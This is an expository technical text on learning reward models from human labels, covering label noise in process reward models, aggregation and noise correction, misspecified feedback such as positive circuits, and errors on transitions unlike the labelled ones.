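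*SCAN* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2025) located these labelling errors by running four completers on the human-labelled solutions in ProcessBench. On problems a completer could rarely solve, it tended to place the first mistake too early, because its continuations failed even after correct steps. A strong completer tended to place the first mistake too late on problems it could usually solve, because it repaired that mistake and failed only after further ones. These late labels were usually close to the true position.

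Agreement with human labels falls below the 86% on harder problems. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* found that hard labels matched human labels on only 61% to 67% of steps in a PRM800K test set. It tested seven completers with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, and the largest did no better than the smallest. A reward model trained on such labels gave a score of 0.89 to a step that treated 481 as prime, although 481 is 13 × 37, and 0.40 to a step that correctly converted the base-3 number 212 to 23 in decimal.

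Mistakes in the labels carry over into the reward models. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on labels from different sources. They tested how well each version found the first error on ProcessBench, and how often it picked a solution with the right answer from eight candidates.

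| Source of the labels | Training solutions | F1 on ProcessBench | F1 on its hardest problems | Right answer, best of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling (*Math-Shepherd* data) | 440,000 | 28.9 | 7.7 | 64.3% |
| Sampling (new data) | 860,000 | 40.1 | 19.8 | 65.9% |
| Language model as judge (same new data) | 860,000 | 46.5 | 36.1 | 65.3% |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 44.3 | 64.9% |

Human labels did best overall at finding errors, despite covering the fewest solutions, though sampled labels beat them 74.0 to 68.2 on the easy GSM8K problems. Sampling and the judge are the easiest to compare fairly, because both labelled the same 860,000 solutions. PRM800K, the human-labelled dataset, contains different solutions, so the human labelling doesn't account for all of its lead.

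In the last column, however, none of the four models beat a majority vote among the eight answers, which was right 66.2% of the time. A model can do well at choosing among finished solutions by recognising right answers, even those reached through faulty steps. Zhang and colleagues checked such solutions by hand and found that faulty steps behind right answers become more common as problems get harder. In ProcessBench solutions with right answers but faulty steps, a model trained on the *Math-Shepherd* data caught the error 3.8% of the time, and a model trained on PRM800K 38.2% of the time. This probably explains why Wang and colleagues, who tested only the choice of final answers, had found their labels better than PRM800K on MATH. They attributed the result to having more data and to a closer match between their training solutions and the tested ones.

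*The Weakest Link Tells It All* tested its method, which learns step scores from labels on whole solutions, against a related kind of mistake. The test replaced 5% to 20% of the correct solutions with flawed ones still labeled "correct", and the method reportedly remained robust. But the experiment fixed the share of false labels in advance, whereas in real data that share grows with difficulty, so the mistakes are systematic.

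### Repeated labels and a model of each labeller

Having several people label each transition and using the majority label reduces errors from slips. If each person is wrong 10% of the time, independently of the others, the majority of three is wrong 2.8% of the time and the majority of five 0.9%. In the room, if people mark 10% of goal transitions unsafe, a majority vote of three raises the learned value of the goal from −0.1 to about +0.7.

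The designer has to take the vote before training. If all three labels go into the training set separately, the network still approaches the frequencies of the individual labels, so the goal is still worth −0.1. Voting also overstates agreement where careful people disagree. If 60% of them would call a step correct, a majority of three will call it correct 65% of the time.

Voting makes labels worse when most people make the same mistake. If nine in ten people overlook a faint trap, a majority of three labelers will overlook it 97% of the time. Voting also helps little when individual labels are very noisy. Three votes reduce an error rate of 40% only to 35%, so the money for extra votes may be better spent on clearer instructions.

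More accurate labellers should get more weight. If the two categories are equally likely beforehand and a labeller errs at rate $e$ on both, their vote should have weight $\log\frac{1-e}{e}$. This is 2.94 for an error rate of 5% and 0.85 for a rate of 30%. One labeller with a 5% error rate therefore outweighs two with a 30% rate who disagree with them, and will be right in about 78% of such cases.

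The error rates can come from transitions with trusted labels, as in the checks on PRM800K's graders. They can also come from agreement alone. Two people with error rates $e_1$ and $e_2$ agree with probability

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(1 + (1-2e_1)(1-2e_2)\bigr)$$

if their slips are independent. Suppose Ana and Ben agree on 77% of transitions, Ana and Cleo on 68%, and Ben and Cleo on 62%. Doubling each rate and subtracting 1 gives 0.54, 0.36 and 0.24. For Ana, $(1-2e)^2$ is then 0.54 × 0.36 / 0.24 = 0.81, so her error rate is 5%. The same method gives 20% for Ben and 30% for Cleo, although nobody knows the right label for a single transition. Dawid and Skene published a general version in 1979, which estimates a full table of mistakes for each observer by maximum likelihood.

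The whole argument depends on the labelers making mistakes independently. If Ana, Ben and Cleo all overlook the same faint trap, the calculation counts their agreement as evidence of skill. Each person's table of mistakes also doesn't show which transitions are hard.

### Correcting for known error rates

If the designer knows how often people confuse each pair of categories, the loss function can include those rates. Let $T_{kc}$ be the probability that someone who should choose $k$ chooses $c$. The network predicts the careful label, and training compares the actual label with what the flip matrix $T$ makes of that prediction:

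$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sum_k p_\theta(k \mid s,a,s')\,T_{kc}$$

After training, the designer drops $T$ and uses $p_\theta$ directly. The correction also slows memorisation. For example, with two categories and a slip rate of 10%, if the network is 99% sure of a transition, a contrary label normally produces a gradient of magnitude 0.99 on the logit. The correction reduces this to 0.07, because a slip already explains the label.

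A designer with a trained classifier can instead change the constants. For the error rates in the three-row table above, values of +2.36 for good, −11.25 for unsafe and +1.25 for neutral restore the average rewards to +1, −10 and 0. But this correction is sensitive to the assumed error rates. If people actually mark only 5% of safe transitions unsafe, the same constants give the goal an average reward of +1.68 and each neutral step +0.63. When reaching the goal ends the episode, three extra neutral steps give more reward than the goal, so the agent does better by wandering around.

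Zhu and Kang tested corrections of this general kind, along with other changes to the training algorithm, on final-answer rewards. When half of the answers were wrong, none did noticeably better than the standard algorithm, and all remained more than 3% below training on clean data. The corrections assume that mistakes occur at known rates regardless of the question, whereas real mistakes depend on the question.

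This difference may also reconcile their results with those of Rad and colleagues, whose theory predicts that noise with a positive Youden's index delays learning but doesn't change its final outcome. If a grader makes random mistakes, the index can be positive for every problem. But if the reference answer to one problem is wrong, the grader rejects every correct solution to it and accepts some wrong ones. The index for that problem is then zero or negative, even if the average over all problems is high.

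### Filtering the data

A simpler approach is to train only on labels that two sources agree on. Zhang and colleagues kept a solution if sampling and a language-model judge placed the first error at the same step. About 40% of the 860,000 solutions passed, and the model trained on them found errors about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels. The filter then kept 1.5 million of a larger set of 3 million solutions, and the final 7-billion-parameter model reached an F1 of 73.5, compared with 61.2 for the 72-billion-parameter judge. The August 2026 survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* reports that such filtering can make automatically generated step labels more reliable.

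Agreement helps because two sources with different weaknesses rarely make the same mistake. Suppose one is right on 80% of steps and the other on 70%, independently. They agree on 62% of steps, and 90% of the agreed labels are right. If both had learned from similar text and misread the same arguments, the gain would be smaller. Keeping only the agreed labels also removes hard cases, because the sources disagree most on those.

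Li, Huang and colleagues found a limit to cleanliness as a goal. They scored each automatically labelled solution by

$$\bigl(u(1-u) + 0.05\bigr)\,R$$

where $u$ is the share of steps labelled correct and $R$ is the average success rate of the continuations from those steps. A solution with 70% correct steps and an $R$ of 0.6 scores 0.156. One with no errors and an $R$ of 0.95 scores 0.048, because it has little to teach about mistakes. One with 70% correct steps and an $R$ of 0.1 scores 0.026, because its "correct" labels are doubtful.

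Training one base model on the best tenth of the data by this score gave an F1 of 65.5, compared with 65.1 for the full data and 62.9 for a random tenth. A second base model needed the best quarter to match its result on the full data. Choosing a quarter by $R$ alone gave the first model an F1 of 62.8, slightly worse than the 63.4 from a random quarter.

Dropping doubtful labels also worked better than reversing them. Li and colleagues tried counting a step as wrong unless at least two or three of its 16 continuations succeeded, and both models got worse as the requirement rose. Zhang and colleagues had found the same with eight continuations. A step with one success in 16 may contain an error that the continuation repaired, or it may be a correct step in a hard problem, so changing all such labels to "wrong" corrects some and makes others incorrect.

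SCAN accounts for the completer's ability by keeping problems that the completer usually solves and dividing the success rate after a step by the success rate from the start, capped at 1. If the completer solves a problem 60% of the time from the start but 30% of the time after a step, that step's label is 0.5. The method applies these soft labels only near the estimated first error, where sampling is least precise. Using a completer with 1.5 billion parameters, Ding and colleagues raised the F1 on ProcessBench from 19.9 to 59.1.

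### Relabelling, by a model or by a person

*Noise-aware Learning* changes the labels in two stages. First, a language model checks each successful continuation and doesn't count it as evidence for the step in question if it explicitly corrects that step. For the completer used in training, this raised the labels' agreement with human labels from 66.5% to 69.3%, and the reward model's F1 from 30.4 to 44.3. The large gain from a small change in accuracy suggests that false "correct" labels are especially harmful. In the second stage, the reward model scores its own training data, its score replaces any label that differs from it by more than a threshold, and training starts again. Three rounds with thresholds of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 raised the F1 to 57.4.

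*Noise-aware Learning* justifies its method by arguing that few wrong labels remain after the first stage, so a strong disagreement usually means a wrong label. With 69.3% agreement, though, about three labels in ten are still wrong. The F1 score shows that the method helped overall, but not that it helped on every kind of step.

Relabelling by model confidence strengthens whichever label is more common among transitions that the network can't tell apart. Suppose 25% of the labels on one kind of good transition are wrongly "not good". The network learns a probability of 0.75, and if it fits the average label in each round, the three rounds raise this to 0.98. Now suppose 75% of the labels are wrong because the transitions are dimly lit. The network learns 0.25. The first round doesn't change the wrong labels, since they differ from the prediction by only 0.25, but it lowers the correct ones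 from 1 to 0.25. The prediction drops to 0.06, and after the third round to 0.02. The network is then confident in the wrong label, and the correct labels from the few people who looked closely no longer have any influence.

Rare events are at risk for the same reason. If an eaten apple looks to the network like many ordinary frames, its correct label has a high loss, just as a slip would. Relabelling can also miss a wrong label that the network has memorised, because the network's score then agrees with it. Designers can avoid this by splitting the data into parts and scoring each part with a network trained on the others.

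It is safer to use the loss only to choose which labels a person rechecks. When most labels on the dim transitions are wrong, the high losses fall on the few correct ones. A person who rechecks those with a brighter picture or more time will find that the label is right and the network is wrong, which no automatic rule could discover. For random slips on rare events, it is even simpler to recheck the rare label. In the earlier example with 1,000 transitions, 49 of the 50 mistakes were among the 68 "good" labels.

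A random sample of labels should be checked too, because labels with low loss can also be wrong. If a check of 100 random labels finds no mistakes, the error rate is below about 3% with 95% confidence. Zhu and Kang also had people repair all of a random sample of 600 human-labelled examples, where the task is to turn a question into a database query. One person proposed each correction and a second verified it. They changed 372 of the 600 labels. Across five base models, training on the original labels gave 5% to 12% lower accuracy than training on the repaired ones.

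## Labels that do not mean what the model assumes

A person can label every transition carefully and still teach an agent the wrong reward. This happens when they use the labels to express something, such as praise for an improvement, that differs from the meaning built into the loss function. Statisticians call a model with a false assumption like this *misspecified*. Collecting more labels averages out random mistakes but doesn't reduce this error.

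### Where the fit ends up

With unlimited labels, maximum likelihood recovers the labellers' true frequencies only if some setting of the model can reproduce them. Halbert White proved in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models* (1982) that the estimate still converges to a well-defined limit even when no setting can, though that limit may or may not be right for the quantity of interest. Stanford's lecture notes *MLE under model misspecification* (2016) identify the limit as the version of the model with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the real distribution of the labels. If no version matches that distribution, adding labels cannot bring the divergence to zero.

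Suppose the true reward for crossing empty floor is 0, but people press +1 whenever the agent seems to be heading for the goal, which is 60% of the time, and 0 otherwise. After 100 labels the estimated reward is about 0.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.50 to 0.70. After 10,000 labels the interval narrows to between 0.59 and 0.61. Both intervals exclude the true value, and the members of an ensemble trained on these labels would all predict about 0.6.

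In this example the model reproduces the labels perfectly, and the only false assumption is that their average is the reward. In other cases the network can't reproduce the labels, for instance because it lacks an input that the labeller had, so it fits a compromise. That compromise leaves evidence in the data, unlike a perfect fit to the wrong quantity.

The usual formula for the width of the interval also relies on the model. If the designer assumes a standard deviation of 0.1 for the labels above, the formula gives a standard error of 0.01 for 100 labels. Their real standard deviation is 0.49, so the correct standard error is 0.049. The *sandwich estimator* in the Stanford notes corrects the standard error by using the observed spread, but the interval is still centred on 0.6.

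Some false assumptions do no harm, because a model can assume the wrong distribution for the labels and still recover their mean. *Pseudo Maximum Likelihood Methods* (Monfort, Trognon and Gourieroux, 1984) gives a necessary and sufficient condition for this. Squared error meets the condition, but absolute error recovers the median instead. If 60% of people label a transition 0 and 40% label it 1, a model trained with absolute error predicts 0, while one trained with squared error predicts 0.4.

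### Praise for improvement

People who train an agent tend to judge it against its own past behaviour. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017), MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues tested this with a virtual dog that had to reach a yellow tile quickly without crossing green ones. Participants learned beforehand that their dog was "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task. In the first two episodes, the bad dog cut across the green tiles, the alright dog made a safe detour and the good dog took the shortest safe path. In the third episode, every dog made the detour. Participants rated each step on a slider from −50 (a mild electric shock) to +50 (praise and treats).

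Everyone rated the same first step in the third episode, but its average rating was +9.8 when the dog had previously behaved badly, −18.3 when it had been alright and −10.8 when it had been good. A reward model that takes only the transition as input has to predict the same number in all three cases.

MacGlashan and colleagues model this feedback as the *advantage* of an action,

$$A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$$

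where $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ and then following the agent's current policy $\pi$, and $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from following $\pi$ throughout. The advantage explains why the rating changes sign, but not everything about the ratings. A dog that had made the detour twice and made it again should get about 0, and it got −18.3. Participants may have been annoyed that two rounds of feedback had taught it nothing, or they may also have compared it with the best path.

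Suppose the returns are 1 for crossing the green, 2 for the detour and 3 for the shortest safe path. While the dog habitually crosses the green, the detour has an advantage of +1. Once the dog has learned to take the shortest path, the detour has an advantage of −1 and the shortest path has an advantage of 0, because it is now what the dog usually does. If people label the detour mostly in the early phase and the shortest path mostly in the late one, a reward model trained on all the labels wrongly ranks the detour higher, even though each label was correct when it was given.

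One repair is to stop treating the feedback as reward. COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), the algorithm that MacGlashan and colleagues propose, uses each signal $f$ to change the policy directly:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\, f\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

Here $\theta$ is the policy's parameters and $\alpha$ is the step size. The update makes an action more likely after positive feedback and less likely after negative feedback. Subtracting a quantity that depends only on the state, such as $V^\pi(s)$, from the return doesn't change the average direction of the update, so advantages work as well as full returns.

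In a test with a small wheeled robot, COACH learned five behaviours in under two minutes each. TAMER, which fits a model to the same kind of feedback, learned only three. It also unlearned behaviour after being praised for it. The trainer first used a rapid burst of key presses to reward the robot for staying near a ball, and these added up to a large target. A single reward for staying later lowered that target, and the robot drove off. The trainer was one of the paper's authors and used strategies that COACH is designed to exploit, so the comparison is weak evidence of how untrained people would fare.

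COACH's guarantees are also limited. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) proves that a variant converges when the feedback equals the advantage exactly. In the deep-network version, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019), the trainer can give only −1, 0 or 1, which indicates the direction of the advantage but not its size. COACH does not learn a reward model, and feedback on an earlier policy is no longer correct once the policy changes, so a person has to keep giving feedback.

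A designer who wants a reward model can instead have people label recorded transitions from agents of mixed skill in random order, so that they have no current policy to compare with. Another option is to store the agent's version with every label and give it to the network as an input during training.

A trainer's silence can also have different meanings. Some trainers punish mistakes and ignore correct actions, while others reward correct actions and ignore mistakes. If the designer records silence as 0 and pools labels from both groups, a 0 can mean either that the action was correct or that it was a mistake. Li and colleagues' study of facial feedback describes an algorithm by Loftin and colleagues that models the trainer's strategy and learns from silence too. It learned faster than algorithms that treat feedback as a number.

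### Pacing in front of the goal

Rewarding progress causes more trouble when the agent adds the labels up. Suppose the goal is five steps away, reaching it ends the episode, and people give +1 for each step towards it and 0 for each step away. With $\gamma$ at 0.9, walking straight there returns

$$1 + 0.9 + 0.9^2 + 0.9^3 + 0.9^4 = 4.10$$

Stepping forward, back, forward and back for ever returns

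$$1 + 0 + 0.9^2 + 0 + 0.9^4 + \dots = \frac{1}{1 - 0.81} = 5.26$$

so the agent prefers pacing. Starting further away doesn't help. From the last square before the goal, entering returns 1, whereas stepping back and pacing returns 4.74, so the agent never enters from any distance.

If people mark each step away from the goal −1, pacing returns only $1/(1+0.9) = 0.53$ and the agent walks to the goal. But they have to mark these steps consistently. If they punish a share $q$ of the backward steps and ignore the rest, stepping back from the last square returns $(0.9 - q)/0.19$. This exceeds 1 unless $q$ is above 0.71, so the agent still paces if the trainer punishes half of the backward steps.

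In *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone (2014) looked at 46 people who had trained agents to play Tetris or drive a car up a hill. Of these, 45 gave more positive than negative feedback overall, and the other gave equal amounts. Even the trainers of the eight Tetris agents that couldn't clear ten lines per game gave more reward than punishment. Knox and Stone call the result the *positive circuits* problem. If the rewards around any loop add up to a positive number, an agent with $\gamma = 1$ can collect an unlimited return by repeating the loop and never finishing the task.

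Knox and Stone took reward models from 19 of the hill-climbing trainers and trained new agents on them with different discount factors. With $\gamma$ at 1, all 19 models led to the worst possible performance, and with $\gamma$ at 0.99, 18 did. The failing agents generally collected more predicted reward than the successful ones. But the trainers had worked with agents that maximized only immediate feedback, and might have labelled differently for agents that also counted future reward. So Knox and Stone ran a second experiment, in a grid world with 30 squares, where each person trained an agent that used the discount factor being tested. Success again declined as $\gamma$ rose, and 86.6% of the trainers created at least one positive circuit. With $\gamma$ at 0.99 or above, most trainers adapted by giving more punishment than reward, but most of their agents still failed. The exact rates are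 uncertain because there were only seven to ten trainers per discount factor.

An agent that chooses by the immediate predicted label, as TAMER does, can't get stuck pacing in this way. At every square, the predicted label is +1 for the step towards the goal and 0 for the step back, so the agent reaches the goal in five steps. It doesn't add up predicted labels over future steps, so it never compares the total for pacing with the total for finishing. A small enough discount factor also prevents pacing. In this example, the agent enters the goal if $\gamma$ is below about 0.62.

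But the labels then specify a route to the goal rather than the goal itself. If someone blocks the corridor, the agent keeps pushing against the obstacle until a person labels the detour, step by step. It also can't find a better route than the one its trainer has in mind. Knox and Stone call the trainer's role here micromanagement. With a high $\gamma$ and labels that reward only the goal, the agent could work out the detour itself.

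Knox and Stone found that some tasks can keep a high discount factor if the agent experiences them as continuing, so that reaching the goal sends it back to the start and rewards keep coming. In the pacing example, walking lap after lap earns +1 at every step, for a return of 10. The best return from pacing is 6.55, which the agent gets by walking to the last square and pacing there. In the grid world, agents trained with this change performed well at every $\gamma$ below 1 that they tried. The change worked less well for agents that update their estimates mostly for nearby states, as many standard algorithms do, so it is probably not a general solution.

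### When the label depends on what happened earlier

Labellers who watch a whole episode remember what happened earlier, but the network may receive only one transition at a time. *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (Early, Bewley and colleagues, 2022) studies *non-Markovian* rewards, which the current state and action don't determine. In two of its tasks, the state contains only the agent's position. In one, the agent earns reward in a treasure zone only if it has already collected a key. In the other, the treasure is worth −1 per step for the first 50 steps and +1 afterwards.

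Suppose people label the treasure +1 when the agent has the key and 0 when it doesn't, and the agent has the key in 30% of the labelled visits. A network whose only input is the agent's position converges to predicting 0.3 for the treasure. An agent trained on this prediction goes straight to the treasure and collects a predicted reward of 0.3 per step, while its true reward is 0. It has no reason to fetch the key, since the key doesn't change the prediction.

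The value the network converges to also depends on who or what produced the data. If a better policy collects the key in 90% of its visits, the same network trained on those visits converges to 0.9. The choice of transitions affects only the precision of the estimate when the model is correct, but when the model is misspecified, it also affects the value the estimate converges to.

The simplest repair is to add the missing fact to the input, such as whether the agent has the key or how much time has passed. If the designer doesn't know what is missing, the network can learn a summary $h$ of the past:

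$$h_{t+1} = \delta(h_t, s_t, a_t), \qquad r_t = R(s_t, a_t, h_{t+1})$$

Early and colleagues learn both functions with a recurrent network, which carries a memory from step to step. They also give $h$ to the agent. Without it, an agent outside the treasure zone couldn't know whether to enter or look for the key, however accurate the reward. Agents trained this way performed as well as agents that received the true rewards and the true hidden facts, and sometimes better. Programs labelled each episode with a single total. Labels for single steps should make the problem easier, because the network wouldn't have to divide a total among the steps.

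A recurrent network's memory can also reproduce the labeller's moods. If a crash annoys someone so much that they mark down the next ten harmless steps, the network learns to do the same, and the agent is penalised for those steps. If the history matters to the true reward, as with the key, the agent should receive the memory. If the history only biases the labeller, the designer should let the network use the memory to explain the labels, then set it to a neutral value when computing rewards. The network fits the labels equally well in both cases, so the designer has to know which applies.

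### Facts the labeller cannot see

Sometimes the reward depends on something the labeller can't see. Suppose a robot carries cups past a camera, and one cup in five spills on the side facing away from it. A careful labeller who sees only the camera image marks every transition "good", because that is the most probable category. With the room's values of +1 for good and −10 for unsafe, the learned reward is +1, but the true average is 0.8 − 2.0 = −1.2. The reward model therefore encourages the robot to keep carrying cups this way when it should stop.

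To label spills correctly, people need more information, such as a second camera view or the cup's weight shown on the screen. Giving the weight only to the network doesn't help, because even though the network could then detect every spill, it would learn that people label light cups "good" too. If the labeller can't be given more information, the designer can ask for the probability of each category instead of the most likely category. A labeller who knows that a fifth of the cups spill would answer 80% good and 20% unsafe, which gives the correct average reward of −1.2. The reward model still can't distinguish the cups that spilled from those that didn't.

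False beliefs about the world have a similar effect. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, had ten people fly a simulated lunar lander. Most flights showed that people misjudged gravity, because they crashed before moving far enough sideways. Someone with the same misconception might label a thrust "good" because they wrongly think it is sufficient. Showing labelers what the thrust led to before asking for the label removes most of their need to predict the outcome.

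### People who want different things

Labellers can also disagree after careful thought because they want different things. Imagine a delivery robot behind a slow walker in a corridor. One group of people wants it to be quick, and another wants it to keep its distance. They rate three behaviours on a scale from −1 to +1:

| Behaviour | Quick group | Cautious group | Average, 60:40 | Average, 50:50 |
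|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overtake | +1.0 | −1.0 | +0.20 | 0.00 |
| Follow behind | 0.0 | +0.4 | +0.16 | +0.20 |
| Stop and wait | −0.5 | +1.0 | +0.10 | +0.25 |

The robot overtakes if the quick group supplies 60% of the labels, but stops and waits if the two groups supply equal numbers. Squared error weights people by how many labels they produce, so the robot's behavior depends on who had more time to label. A designer who wants to avoid the worst outcome for either group would have the robot follow behind, but neither mix of labels produces that behavior.

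Methods that correct random mistakes make this worse, because they treat a consistent difference in judgment as error. Suppose Ana and Ben always agree, and Cleo differs from both on 30% of the transitions because she is more cautious. Estimating error rates from agreement gives Ana and Ben a rate of 0% and Cleo a rate of 30%, even though she made no mistakes. A majority vote discards her label wherever she disagrees.

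It is better to record who gave each label and train the network to predict each person's or group's labels separately, for example with one output head per group. The designer can then see where the groups differ and choose how to combine their labels, or let each building choose for its own robots, since that choice can't be derived from a loss function. Hong and colleagues likewise note that reward learning in general doesn't specify whose reward to learn or how to combine different people's values.

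### How much a small error matters

No model of human behaviour is exactly right, so it matters whether a nearly correct model leads to inferring a nearly correct reward. The main theoretical results concern *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers a reward from demonstrations. It usually assumes that people are more likely to choose better actions.

In the more pessimistic of their two results, Hong and colleagues proved that when actions are continuous, a person's behaviour can be as close as you like to the assumed model while the inferred reward is off by more than half the largest possible squared distance. The example is contrived, because the person deviates from the model at exactly the actions in the dataset.

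The hopeful result requires the log-probability of each action to be strongly concave in the reward parameters, so that the likelihood has one peak and falls away from it at least at some minimum rate. If $c$ is that rate, $\theta^*$ the true parameters and $\tilde\theta$ the inferred ones, then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde\theta - \theta^*\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\, D$$

where $D$ is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the person's behaviour and the model. In the lunar lander task, the parameter is the position of the landing pad as a fraction of the screen's width. With $D = 0.02$ and $c = 0.5$, the squared error is at most 0.08, so the typical error is at most 0.28 of the width. With $c = 0.01$ the bound is 4, or twice the width of the screen, and guarantees nothing.

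Their bound on the effect of short-sightedness is even looser. With four actions, rewards up to 1, and a person who discounts at 0.8 when the model assumes 0.9, the bound on the divergence is 40. Someone who always picks the same one of four actions has a divergence of only 1.39 from a model that picks at random. The experiments are better evidence than the bounds. In grid worlds and the lunar lander, with several simulated biases, smaller errors in the model of the person were associated with smaller errors in the reward. Hong and colleagues found the same when they replaced the simulated person with a policy that imitated their ten human pilots, though pooling the pilots into one policy hid any differences between them.

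Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, are more cautious. They derive exact conditions for how far a person may depart from each standard model before the inferred reward becomes wrong, and they expect every realistic model to be misspecified. The earlier results they review are mixed. In one, a wrong assumption about which options the person was choosing between had catastrophic effects in some cases. In another, Armstrong and Mindermann found that when an algorithm biased toward simple explanations learns the reward and the model of the person together from the same data, some of the solutions it can reach are useless.

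Learning from labels avoids some of the assumptions needed to learn from demonstrations. To learn from a demonstration, an algorithm has to infer the person's plan, so it must assume how well they plan and how far ahead they look. A label describes the transition more directly. If the network is flexible and has enough labels, its error on a transition equals the bias of the average label for that transition. The encouraging bound above doesn't carry over to neural networks, because their likelihood isn't concave in the weights.

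Labeling errors do their damage later, when the agent sums the rewards. Over an endless episode, a constant bias of 0.1 per step adds up to 1 with $\gamma$ at 0.9, and to 10 with $\gamma$ at 0.99. In the pacing example, changing one label from −1 to 0 determines whether the agent ever reaches the goal. Small errors in the labels are safe only if they don't accumulate along any path the agent can repeat.

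Armstrong and Mindermann's problem also applies to labels of single transitions. People who want the agent to make progress for its own sake give the same labels as people who want it to reach the goal and praise progress along the way. Distinguishing the two groups therefore requires evidence other than those labels.

### Telling misspecification from noise

Noise averages out within any group of labels, but many kinds of misspecification don't. *Maximum Likelihood Specification Testing and Conditional Moment Tests* (Newey, 1985) studies tests built on this idea. If the model is right, the *residuals* (each label minus its prediction) should average zero however the designer groups them, as long as the grouping doesn't use the labels. Useful groupings are by labeller, agent version, time in the session and earlier events in the episode.

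Suppose 400 held-out labels have residuals with a standard deviation of 0.5. They average +0.10 for the 200 labels from the first half of each session and −0.10 for the 200 from the second half. The standard error of the difference is 0.05, so the gap of 0.20 is four standard errors and very unlikely to be noise. The labellers have probably become stricter, or the agent has changed and they are comparing it with how it behaved earlier. Grouping the residuals by whether the agent had the key would reveal the treasure problem in the same way.

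To find out which explanation is right, the designer can repeat the dog experiment on their own task by showing the same transition to some people after recordings of bad behaviour and to others after recordings of good behaviour. With the spread of ratings that MacGlashan and colleagues saw, 13 people per group would be enough for the gap between the "bad" and "alright" conditions to equal three standard errors. An effect a quarter as large would need about 200 per group. Relabelling the same transitions also helps to sort out disagreements. If two people still disagree after looking carefully at the same information a second time, the designer should suspect that they have different values and ask them for their reasons.

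Tests on the residuals cannot detect a misreading that all labellers share. If they all praise progress consistently, the network fits their labels perfectly and every group of residuals averages zero. The designer then has to compare the model with a different kind of judgement, such as which of two whole episodes people prefer. For the pacing agent, one such comparison is enough to reveal the error. The model gives 5.26 to the episode in which the agent paces forever and 4.10 to the one in which it reaches the goal, but anyone who wanted the agent to reach the goal will prefer the second.

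## Predictions on transitions unlike the labelled ones

Even if every label is correct and means what the designer thinks it means, the labels leave much of the reward model undetermined. The loss is a sum over labelled transitions, so two networks that make the same predictions on those transitions have the same loss, however much they differ on others. The prediction for an unlabelled transition depends on which features it shares with the labelled ones, and on the network's starting weights, architecture and regularisation.

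Suppose a lamp in the room lights up whenever the agent is in the goal. A linear model has one feature for being in the goal and one for the lamp being on. In the labelled transitions, both features are 1 in the goal and 0 everywhere else, and people give the goal a label of 1 and everything else 0. Any two weights that add up to 1 fit these labels perfectly, including 5 and −4. Gradient descent from zero gives each feature a weight of 0.5, because the gradients for the two weights are always equal. If someone then switches on the lamp while the agent is elsewhere, the model predicts a reward of 0.5 when the true reward is 0.

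A more conspicuous feature gets more of the credit. If the lamp's feature has the value 3 when lit, gradient descent ends at weights of 0.1 for the goal and 0.3 for the lamp, so a lit lamp alone earns 0.9 and the goal alone earns 0.1. A million more labels of the same kind wouldn't change this, but one label for a lit lamp with the agent elsewhere would fix both weights. (The trap that the early models in the room experiment missed was a similar gap in the labels.)

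### How the error grows under a new policy

Let $e(x)$ be the size of the model's error on transition $x$, measured against the true reward. Let $d_L(x)$ be that transition's share of the labelled data and $d_\pi(x)$ its share of the steps that a policy $\pi$ takes. The policy's average error is then

$$\sum_x d_\pi(x)\,e(x) = \sum_x \frac{d_\pi(x)}{d_L(x)}\,d_L(x)\,e(x) \;\le\; \max_x \frac{d_\pi(x)}{d_L(x)} \times \sum_x d_L(x)\,e(x)$$

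In words, the error under the new policy is at most the error on the labelled distribution times the largest ratio of visit frequencies.

Suppose a region of the room accounts for 0.5% of the labelled data, and the model is off by 1 everywhere in that region and exactly right elsewhere. Its average error on the labelled distribution is 0.005. If a policy spends half its time in the region, the region's share of the policy's transitions is 100 times its share of the labelled data, so the bound is 100 × 0.005 = 0.5. The model's actual average error on the policy's transitions is also 0.5, so the bound can't be improved in general.

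If the region has no labels, the ratio is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing. The error on the right-hand side must be the error on new transitions from the labelled distribution, because a network that has memorised its labels can have a training error near zero.

The bound describes the worst case, in which the policy shifts to exactly the transitions where the reward model is wrong. A policy that shifted at random would usually do better, but an agent that maximises predicted reward tends to choose transitions whose reward the model overestimates.

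### Models trained on exact rewards

When labels are wrong or misread, it is hard to tell how much harm unfamiliar transitions do by themselves. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) avoided both problems by fitting reward models directly to the exact reward of each transition, using transitions collected from an expert policy.

In one of their tasks, an agent moves through a small grid, which the network receives as greyscale images of 11 × 11 pixels. At the start of each episode, the goal block appears in the top left or the bottom right corner with equal probability. The reward is 1 when the agent covers the goal block, and 0 otherwise. To compute this reward correctly, a model has to find the goal in the image from before the move and check whether the agent covers that spot in the image from after it.

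The researchers first computed a *saliency map*, which gives the slope of the predicted reward with respect to each pixel. The slopes were much larger for the image after the move than for the image before it, so the model couldn't be computing the reward the proper way. They guessed that it used a simpler rule, predicting 0 if a goal block is visible after the move and 1 otherwise. This rule is always right in the training data because the goal block disappears only when the agent covers it.

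They then tested the guess with scenes drawn by hand.

| Altered scene | True reward | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| No goal block anywhere | 0 | Close to 1 |
| Two goal blocks, agent reaches one | 1 | Close to 0 |
| Many goal blocks, agent reaches one | 1 | Negative |

All three results fit the simpler rule, and the last one suggests that the model subtracts something for each visible block.

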